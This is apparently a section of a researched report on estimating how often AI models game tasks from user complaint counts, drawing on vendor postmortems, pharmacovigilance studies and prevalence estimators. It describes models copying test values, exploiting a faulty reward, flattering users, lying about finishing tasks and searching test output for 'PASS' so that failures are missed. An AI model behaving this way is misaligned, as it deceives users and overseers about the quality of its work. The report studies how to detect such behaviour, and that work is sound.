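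The caching bug was harder to find. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where the model can refer back to why it made an edit. To save costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program instead cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Some users complained that they reached their usage limits too quickly, and Anthropic believes this had the same cause.

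The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had revealed no problem. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance from this change.

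The three changes affected different users at different times, so anyone reading the complaints as they came in would have seen a vague, inconsistent decline. From March 26 to April 7, a user could have both the lower effort setting and the caching bug, and from April 10 to April 16 none of the changes was in effect. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

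Laurenzo's issue compares logs from two periods. The later one ended on March 23, so the caching bug can't explain any of the decline between them.

Gaming would probably take longer to notice than these faults did. Each fault began on a particular day, and users could compare Claude's work with the same model's work from a week earlier. A model that learned in training to copy test values does so from the day of its release, and its output passes the tests that users run. But the behavior doesn't disappear after four days, so evidence of it can accumulate for as long as people use the model.

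### The three bugs of August 2025

Anthropic had gone through a similar episode the previous summer, which its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces to three bugs in the systems that run its models. The first began on August 5 and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some users complained early that month, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from ordinary variation. It began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

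By then, two more bugs had appeared, on August 25 and 26, and the first had become worse on August 29. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic fixed two of the problems on September 4 and 5, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It described them to users on September 9, five weeks after the first bug began, and said on September 12 that it had identified the causes of all the reported problems.

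The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and about 30% of Claude Code users encountered it at least once. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could have repeated failures while a colleague had none. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that the bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware platforms, so the reports didn't point to any single cause.

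Anthropic admitted, in a passage Willison quotes, that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting." One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

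*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had investigated complaints of a decline and found no single large cause. The team also found smaller faults and gradual shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes a fault that the team may have missed. It first shipped on October 1, 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The developer reported its cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after it shipped, and OpenAI fixed it promptly. This is the developer's own account, and it doesn't establish how many of the original complaints the fault explains.

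### Estimating the reports still to come

Since complaints keep arriving for weeks or months, an early count is bound to be too low. Insurers have the same difficulty with accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet, and their standard correction can be applied to complaints. If *R*(*d*) is the number of reports received by day *d*, and *F*(*d*) is the share of all eventual reports that had arrived by that day after past releases, the estimated total is

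*N* = *R*(*d*) / *F*(*d*)

Suppose past releases had received 30% of their eventual reports by day 7. If a new model has 120 reports on day 7, the developer can expect about 120 / 0.30 = 400 in all. If the new model's share by day 7 is actually 25%, the total will be 480, and if it is 35%, about 343.

Epidemiologists call this kind of estimate nowcasting. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) grouped cases by the day of an event, such as a patient's test, and by how long the report took to arrive. Records for older days were nearly complete, but those for recent days still lacked the slowest reports. The model estimated the cases not yet reported from the pattern of delays in recent weeks.

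This works only if new reports arrive at about the same pace as old ones. When laboratories added a day of processing in June 2022, the researchers added a day to the delays in their older records to match, which they could do because they worked closely with the people who handled the data. An AI developer could likewise adjust for a change to its own feedback form. But *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), which studies late reports of political violence, emphasizes that nowcasting requires a good understanding of what causes the delays, and nobody has that understanding for reports of a trick that hasn't been discovered yet.

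Suppose the new model's gaming is harder to notice than the problems in past releases, so only 10% of the eventual reports arrive in the first week.

| | Same delays as before | Harder to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports by day 7 | 30% | 10% |
| Reports by day 7 | 120 | 120 |
| Share of reports by day 30 | 60% | 25% |
| Reports by day 30 | 240 | 300 |
| Eventual reports | 400 | 1,200 |

On day 7 the two cases look identical, and the correction gives 400 for both. By day 30 the developer has 300 reports instead of the expected 240, which suggests that the assumed delays are wrong. However, an increase in use could also explain the extra reports.

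Even a perfect correction estimates only how many reports will eventually arrive, not how many gamed outputs there were. Overton and colleagues had a comparable problem with symptom onset dates. The share of cases with a recorded date fell from over 90% before June 2022 to around 50% by mid-July, because the questionnaires had become optional. This made the outbreak appear to grow more slowly than it did, and their model didn't correct for it. Similarly, a gamed output that no user notices will be missing from the complaint record however long the developer waits.

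### Do reports peak soon after a launch?

In 1984, J. C. P. Weber reported that side-effect reports for a class of anti-inflammatory drugs in the United Kingdom peaked around the end of the second year on sale and then declined. Drug safety researchers now call this pattern the Weber effect, and have long debated whether reports naturally follow it. If AI complaints did, a developer could mistake users' fading interest for an improvement in the model.

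The original finding was narrower than the version that later authors often cite. Weber attributed the decline to fewer reports of mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. Under British guidelines at the time, doctors were also supposed to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, which may partly explain the peak.

In *The Weber Effect*, Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) looked for the pattern in 334,984 US reports about 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then leveled off. Only six of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline showed a significant one. The researchers counted reports without dividing by the number of patients, so growing use could have concealed a fall in the reporting rate. Most of them worked for a company that sold analyses of this database, which gave them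 an interest in finding the database reliable.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Diverging Safety Signals* (Belančić, Mas and colleagues, 2025) found an early peak in reports for one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports about that drug later fell by 16% a year, but patients may have been switching to the newer alternatives. Reports about the other two drugs, which had been on the market for less time, showed no significant decline.

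Reports can also peak early because harm is more common then. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* used data from a program that followed all patients taking iguratimod, an arthritis drug, rather than relying on voluntary reports. Reactions were most frequent just after launch and fell significantly after the manufacturer introduced safety measures. Complaints about an AI model might also fall because the developer has fixed something.

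Software reviews can peak much sooner after a release than drug reports. *Mining user reviews of COVID contact-tracing apps* (2020) found that most reviews of Scotland's app appeared on the day of its launch and the day after. By the fourth day, the app was getting fewer than 25 reviews a day. The paper questions how well people could have judged the app's battery use or alerts after at most 48 hours. First-day reviews would be even less informative about a packing function that fails in its sixth month.

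### When a problem makes the news

Publicity can increase reports even if the product hasn't changed. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-purchasing agency switched about 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) counted the side effects that patients and health professionals reported to the national monitoring center.

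Before any coverage, the center received an average of 6 reports a month. The average rose to 25.5 during a period of newspaper coverage and to 79.25 during four months when television news covered the switch. It later returned to its earlier level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Reports of dizziness, which the broadcasts hadn't mentioned, also rose, from 0.2 to 7 a month.

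MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people either experience symptoms because they expect them or blame a medicine for symptoms they would have had anyway. But some patients may have had real reactions they hadn't thought to report before, and a count of reports can't separate these explanations. *Health Scares* describes similar surges after coverage of other medicines, including the HPV vaccine.

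Official warnings seem to affect reporting less than television does. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared the number of reports before and after safety alerts from the US Food and Drug Administration. For 43 drugs, it also made the same comparison around a sham date five quarters before the real alert. Reports rose by at least 50% for 7 of these drugs in the two quarters after the real alert, and also for 7 in the two quarters after the sham date. The sham dates came earlier in each drug's life, when reports may still have been growing, so this comparison could hide a modest effect. Quarterly totals can also hide a surge that lasts only a few weeks.

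European regulators publish a list of medicines that need extra monitoring. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) studied 11 substances added to this list in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* They found no immediate jump in reports for any of the substances when regulators added them, but a gradual increase afterward.

Some AI users expect a decline before it happens. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) studied Reddit posts around model releases and found that the share describing a decline in performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. The model did have a bug at the end of that month, but when it was released, one user was already urging others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic made it worse. Anthropic also introduced weekly usage limits around the same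 time, which gave people another reason to be angry.

Publicity can also distort the correction for late reports. Suppose a gamed behavior will eventually draw 400 reports, and 30% would normally arrive by day 7. A popular post on day 5 persuades some users to report sooner, so 200 reports arrive by day 7 instead of 120. Dividing 200 by 0.30 then gives an estimate of about 667, although the total will still be 400. The developer can guard against this by asking users when the problem occurred, as well as recording when they reported it. If many of the new reports describe sessions from before the post, the post has probably prompted users to report earlier problems, and the jump in reports isn't a sign that the model has suddenly become worse.

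## How do changes in tone distort complaint counts?

Complaints can also jump because a new model sounds different. Users notice a colder or chattier tone in the first reply, but they may take months to discover a gamed output. A release often changes both the tone and the amount of gaming, so a rise in complaints may reflect either or both, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Tone can affect several terms in the complaint-rate equation. Someone irritated by a curt model may write "this thing is useless," and if a developer wrongly classifies that as a report of gaming, *f* rises. A friendly model may make users more forgiving, which lowers *r*. It may also make them more trusting, so they check its work less and *v* falls.

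The resulting error can run in either direction. Suppose a developer compares an old model with two possible replacements, one curter and one friendlier.

| Per 100,000 interactions | Old model | Curter release | Friendlier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed interactions | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of gamed interactions that users report | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Complaints about gaming | 60 | 30 | 45 |
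| Complaints about tone | 40 | 140 | 15 |
| All complaints | 100 | 170 | 60 |

Compared with the old model, the curter release games half as often but draws 70% more complaints, while the friendlier release games 50% more often but draws 40% fewer.

### How a complaint about tone exposed a faulty reward

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company then checked the model's replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

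In March 2026, users and OpenAI staff noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI then found that the habit was concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

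The prompt explained only part of the difference. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had also used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score responses with creature words higher than responses to the same task without them.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a habit by using the model's own responses as examples.

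This is arguably a mild case of gaming, since mentioning a goblin could raise the score without making an answer any wittier. But a creature metaphor can also make an answer playful, so not every mention of a goblin was a failure.

The original complaints were useful even though users had named neither the goblins nor the reward. A developer who dismissed them as a matter of taste would have had no reason to check the model's vocabulary. But the complaints were only loosely related to the goblins. OpenAI counted goblins because a researcher happened to suggest it, and it doesn't claim that they made the model seem overfamiliar.

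### The launch of GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, complaints surged even though one gamed behavior, flattery, had apparently become less common. OpenAI had trained the model to flatter users less after the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also described a change in tone, calling the model "less effusively agreeable" and noting that it used fewer unnecessary emojis. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default on August 7, and most users lost access to GPT-4o.

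Many users were furious about the launch of GPT-5. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users mourned models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners, while developers complained of worse performance. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a Reddit post calling the launch a bait-and-switch received 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

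Meanwhile, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a large drop in sycophancy. In a test on messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it used similar graders to train and test the model, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery those graders detect. OpenAI also calls the results from real traffic preliminary and doesn't report how common sycophancy was to begin with.

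Deception, which is closer to the postage example, also became less common. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task because lying earns a high reward. In conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% for o3, an earlier reasoning model, to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

Public complaints therefore rose while measured sycophancy fell. OpenAI hasn't published complaint rates from before and after the launch, so the size of the increase is unknown. The increase also had possible causes other than the new tone. The program that chose which model would answer each message broke for part of the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (notes quoted in Willison, 2025). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’*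 (2025) reports that users also complained about slow replies and tight message limits, and that some suspected OpenAI had shortened the answers to save money.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the #keep4o protest over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Posts that talked about losing the choice of model often also demanded rights for users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how the typical ChatGPT user felt.

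Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 30.6% cited its style or the quality of its responses. Posting was heaviest around February 13, 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The number of posts seems to have tracked OpenAI's decisions about access to the old model, so post counts are a poor measure of how the newer models behaved.

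By then, only 0.1% of users were still using GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

Some protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They ran each of 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, five times on each of three models, and an automated grader scored every reply. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, and the three models' empathy scores did not differ significantly. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for detecting crises (9.20, against 8.41) but lower for the safety of its advice (9.28, against 9.70).

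This doesn't prove users imagined the change. The researchers instructed every model to be warm, which may have removed the difference users had noticed. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the larger model most people first encountered in August 2025.

Users may also have missed the flattery itself. OpenAI concedes that reducing sycophancy can reduce satisfaction. If users did miss it, some of the complaints were a direct result of less gaming, and a developer who tried to lower the count could restore the behavior that training had removed.

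### Changed behavior and lost capability

In 2023, people were already accusing OpenAI of making its models worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found large differences. Many readers took this as proof that the model had declined.

One test asked whether a number was prime. Every number in the study's first version was prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The apparent loss of mathematical ability was a change in which answer the model guessed.

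The reply distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Fine-tuning, the further training that developers regularly do after the main training, can change behavior a lot while leaving capability much the same.

Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version had stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. But the 84.0% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. The new composites were drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and every other number prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with such small factors. However,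 Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound.

The programming results show more clearly how a change in manner can look like a decline. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, despite being told to write only code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version.

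A company whose software ran the answers automatically would have had good reason to complain, even while a programmer who copied the code by hand saw an improvement. So a report that a model "got worse" can be accurate even though the model has lost no ability and games no more than before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it, so some may perceive a decline when nothing has changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was very hard to tell whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

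### Prices, limits and refusals

Refusals can increase complaints without any change in gaming. In the same 2023 comparison, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Sometimes the refusal doesn't come from the model. When Claude refused to work on a poetry book in 2026, a commenter quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026) blamed a copyright filter that didn't account for the book's entry into the US public domain that January.

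Users also complain about price and missing features, as they did when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) links to comments on the technology forum Hacker News. The user jorl17 called the model cocky and said it acted without permission. george_max cited figures showing that the cost per task had risen by about 15%, although Anthropic had estimated a 25% decrease. exabrial objected to the removal of a feature that showed the model's reasoning. In a separate thread about Claude Opus, ghoul2 wrote that the model had run its tests and searched the results for "PASS", so it missed four failures.

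Of these four comments, only the one about "PASS" resembles gaming, and it could describe an honest mistake by a different model. A tally of that week's negative reactions would have counted a price increase and a possibly gamed check together.

Developers can also make several changes within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time on January 10, 2026, and accidentally shortened the extended setting as well. It changed GPT-5.2 Instant's tone on January 22, announced GPT-4o's retirement on January 29, restored the extended setting on February 4, and adjusted GPT-5.2 Instant's style again on February 10. It retired GPT-4o on February 13. Nobody could tell from a monthly total of complaints about ChatGPT which of these changes had upset people.

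### Separating tone from gaming

The easiest way to separate the causes is to sort complaints by content. In the example at the start of this section, a developer who counts only complaints about gaming sees them fall from 60 to 30 with the curter release, which correctly suggests that gaming has halved. With the friendlier release, they fall from 60 to 45 even though gaming has risen by half. Sorting works only if people are equally likely to notice and report gaming whatever the model's tone.

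Counting complaints also assumes that people say what is wrong. About 60% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could interpret gave no explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Even a detailed complaint may describe a symptom that has a different cause, as the complaints about overfamiliarity probably did.

A developer can measure the effect of tone directly with a randomized test. The developer gives the old model the new tone, for instance by editing its system prompt, and randomly assigns users to the old or the new style. OpenAI's January 22 change was such an edit, so a developer can alter a model's tone without retraining it. In the example, the old model with the friendlier tone would draw 45 complaints per 100,000 interactions, including 30 about gaming. The friendlier release draws 60, including 45 about gaming. Because both models now have the same tone, the increase from 30 to 45 correctly reflects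 the 50% rise in gaming.

Such a test needs a lot of data because complaints are rare. If complaints are independent, the difference between 45 and 60 complaints, with 100,000 interactions in each group, is about 1.5 times the usual random variation. At the same complaint rates, with about 400,000 interactions in each group, the difference would be close to three times the usual variation.

The test also works only if the new prompt changes nothing but the tone, which is hard to arrange. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found that prompts written to make a model more or less agreeable also changed its accuracy. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth separately from how far it tailored its replies to the user. Trust didn't differ significantly among the four versions, but when the chatbot had no added warmth, people perceived tailored replies as warmer than untailored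 ones. A neutral version may also seem warm. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth on average and the neutral one 4.78, which the researchers still considered warm.

Developers can compare products that use the same model with different prompts. If only one product's users complain, the prompt or the product's design is a likely cause. If the behavior appears in both, training is a more likely cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. Its training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward. OpenAI then added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins and published a command that removes the instruction.

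This comparison assumes that the products have similar users and tasks. Programmers may put up with a blunt reply that upsets someone seeking comfort, and they have more opportunities to discover a copied test value. The comparison also assumes that both products use the same model. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. Running the same prompts through both products avoids the difference in users, but it measures the model's behavior instead of complaints.

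The most direct approach is to measure the suspected behavior in a random sample of real traffic, as OpenAI did for sycophancy. This removes the effect of tone on who complains, but a grader can still mistake tone for gaming. After the protest, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer by having it use phrases such as "good question" more often. Its internal tests found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. A grader that counted every "good question" as flattery would have reported an increase even if the model had become no more willing to endorse bad ideas. Counting words also takes judgment. When OpenAI searched for other overused creature words, it identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

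Direct measurement also finds only what the developer thinks to look for. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it measured sycophancy but not emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests that the company ran later. The August 15 version scored 0.507 on emotional reliance, so nearly half of its responses to these test conversations broke OpenAI's rules. The version released on October 3 scored 0.976.

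## Can a complaint rate be turned into an estimate of prevalence?

A developer can estimate prevalence from a complaint rate only with outside information about how users report gaming and how staff sort the reports. A plausible error in that information can change the estimate from 4% to 43%.

### Solving the equation

The complaint rate is *c* = *p* · *v* · *r* · *k* + (1 − *p*) · *f*, where *v*, *r* and *k* are the probabilities that a user notices a problem, that the user reports it and that the developer recognizes the report, and *f* is the false-report rate. Solving for the prevalence gives

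*p* = (*c* − *f*) / (*v* · *r* · *k* − *f*)

The numerator removes false reports from the count, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for gamed interactions that never led to a counted report.

In an invented example, a developer counts 400 reports in 1,000,000 sessions, so *c* is 0.0004. Users report 2% of the problems they notice (*r* = 0.02), and the developer recognizes 80% of those reports (*k* = 0.8). The estimate then depends on the two remaining unknowns.

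| Gamed sessions in which users notice a problem (*v*) | False reports per million honest sessions (*f*) | Estimated prevalence (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 43% |
| 2% | 100 | 136% |
| 50% | 200 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 400 | 0% |
| 50% | 500 | −1.3% |

Every row uses the same 400 reports. A prevalence of 136% or −1.3% is impossible, so the developer would know that some assumption was wrong. But 3.8% and 43% are both possible, and the developer can't tell from the count which is more likely.

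The count does set a minimum for *p* if the developer knows enough about the other quantities. With *r*, *k* and *f* as in the first row, *p* must be at least 1.9%, because users can't notice more than 100% of gamed sessions. If the developer knows only *f*, the minimum drops to 0.03%. If *f* is also unknown, the minimum is zero, because all 400 reports could be false.

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' outputs. The formula uses the test's sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of other cases that it does not flag. If complaints are the test, the sensitivity is *v* · *r* · *k* and the specificity is 1 − *f*.

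The formula works well for good tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers' points were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The formula's denominator was therefore 0.84, compared with 0.0079 for the complaint example in the first row of the table above. An extra 100 false positives per million would raise the estimate by about 0.01 percentage points in the reviewer study and by 1.3 points in the complaint example. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small.

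The formula also gives impossible answers in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a language model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the paper estimated the checker's specificity from only three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

A count of zero causes a different problem, because scaling it up still gives zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 test conversations, but the automated quality gate flagged none of them.

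The gate's failure resembles a very low *k*. The language model that graded the agent noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it scored 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under "brand voice", and the gate didn't use its scores. Similarly, a developer who files complaints about hard-coded prices under "calculation errors" could have plenty of evidence and still have a count of zero.

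Zero complaints may also mean only that the product has few users. With *v* at 5% and no false reports, a model that games 4% of 10,000 sessions produces an average of 0.32 counted complaints, so the developer would receive none about 73% of the time.

### Comparing two periods

A developer who can't estimate prevalence may still hope to learn whether it has risen or fallen. If there are no false reports, the ratio of complaint rates in two periods is

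*c*<sub>2</sub> / *c*<sub>1</sub> = (*p*<sub>2</sub> / *p*<sub>1</sub>) · (*v*<sub>2</sub> · *r*<sub>2</sub> · *k*<sub>2</sub>) / (*v*<sub>1</sub> · *r*<sub>1</sub> · *k*<sub>1</sub>)

The ratio of complaint rates in two periods equals the ratio of prevalences only if the product *v* · *r* · *k* is the same in both. The three probabilities can change individually as long as the changes cancel out.

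Suppose a new model games 2% of sessions, down from 4%, but describes its shortcuts more openly, so *v* rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If *r* and *k* stay the same, complaints rise by 25%, from 128 to 160 per million sessions, even though gaming has halved.

False reports distort the ratio even when everything else stays constant. If 100 reports per million are false in both periods and the total falls from 400 to 250, complaints have fallen by 37.5%, but genuine reports have fallen from 300 to 150, so gaming has halved. The developer has to subtract the false reports before comparing the two periods, and allow for reports that haven't arrived yet.

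Among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share that Sharma and colleagues flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase. Signs of user vulnerability became more common too, but the researchers couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about it, or whether a different group of people had started leaving ratings.

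### Adding assumptions about who leaves ratings

*A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* describes the same problem for cities that rely on residents to report fallen trees or flooded basements. Without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish unreported events from events that never happened. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would produce the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

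Morandi and Viswanathan tried to overcome this by adding assumptions about how people use rating buttons. They wanted to estimate quality, meaning the share of responses that satisfy users, and not the prevalence of gaming. Their method sorts interactions into topics and looks at two numbers for each topic: how many interactions received a rating, and how many of the ratings were positive. These depend on three unknowns: the quality, *q*, the probability *a* that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and the probability *b* that a dissatisfied user does. If people rate honestly,

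thumbs-ups per interaction = *q* · *a*

thumbs-downs per interaction = (1 − *q*) · *b*

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Suppose a topic has 10,000 interactions, with 300 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs. The ratings are 75% positive, close to the share in Claude's sampled ratings in late 2024. At least three situations fit these counts exactly.

| Quality | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users' likelihood of rating, relative to satisfied users |
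|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 times |
| 75% | 4.0% | 4.0% | Equal |
| 88% | 3.4% | 8.5% | 2.5 times |

A hundred times as many ratings in the same proportions would fit all three equally well.

Morandi and Viswanathan used Bayesian models, which start with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and update it with the data. Their models also used ratings from other topics to inform the estimates for topics with few ratings. In the most successful version, the priors put the rating rate at about 7% for satisfied users and about 2.5 times that for dissatisfied users. These priors were wide, and the prior for quality was even wider.

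They tested the models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several models' answers to each prompt. They took 20,000 answers to 5,000 prompts and counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. Their software grouped the prompts by topic into 18 groups and discarded about half the prompts because they didn't fit any topic well. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. The simulated users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating when dissatisfied as when satisfied, depending on the topic.

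| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 62.5% | |
| Raw share of positive ratings | 26.2% | |
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to rate within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Different rates for the two groups, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Different rates in each topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Different rates in each topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

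The informed model reduced the error from 36 percentage points to 8, and only its interval contained the true value. Its interval also contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with new random response rates, but the typical interval was about 40 points wide. A developer who learns that between 38% and 72% of responses are satisfactory doesn't know whether most users are satisfied. An interval that wide would be useless for a problem that affects 2% of interactions.

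The narrow intervals are more dangerous because they suggest precision the estimates don't have. The model that treated satisfied and dissatisfied users alike produced intervals typically less than 6 points wide, and they missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. It also predicted held-out feedback counts almost as well as the informed model did, so a developer can't find the right model by checking which one fits the feedback best.

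### Do the assumptions hold?

The simulation favored the informed model because the model's prior was centered on the true average response rate among satisfied users. Those rates varied evenly between 2% and 12% across topics, for an average of 7%. Real developers may not guess the average as accurately.

Morandi and Viswanathan also varied how overrepresented dissatisfied users were. The informed model's error stayed between 4 and 13 points, while the raw ratings were off by as much as 43. But when dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the raw ratings were off by only 2.5 points, and the informed model was off by 12.5 because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

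The researchers argue that developers can estimate suitable priors from the counts of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. In their example, 5% of interactions receive a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. If the developer provisionally assumes that half of all responses are good, then satisfied users must rate 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%.

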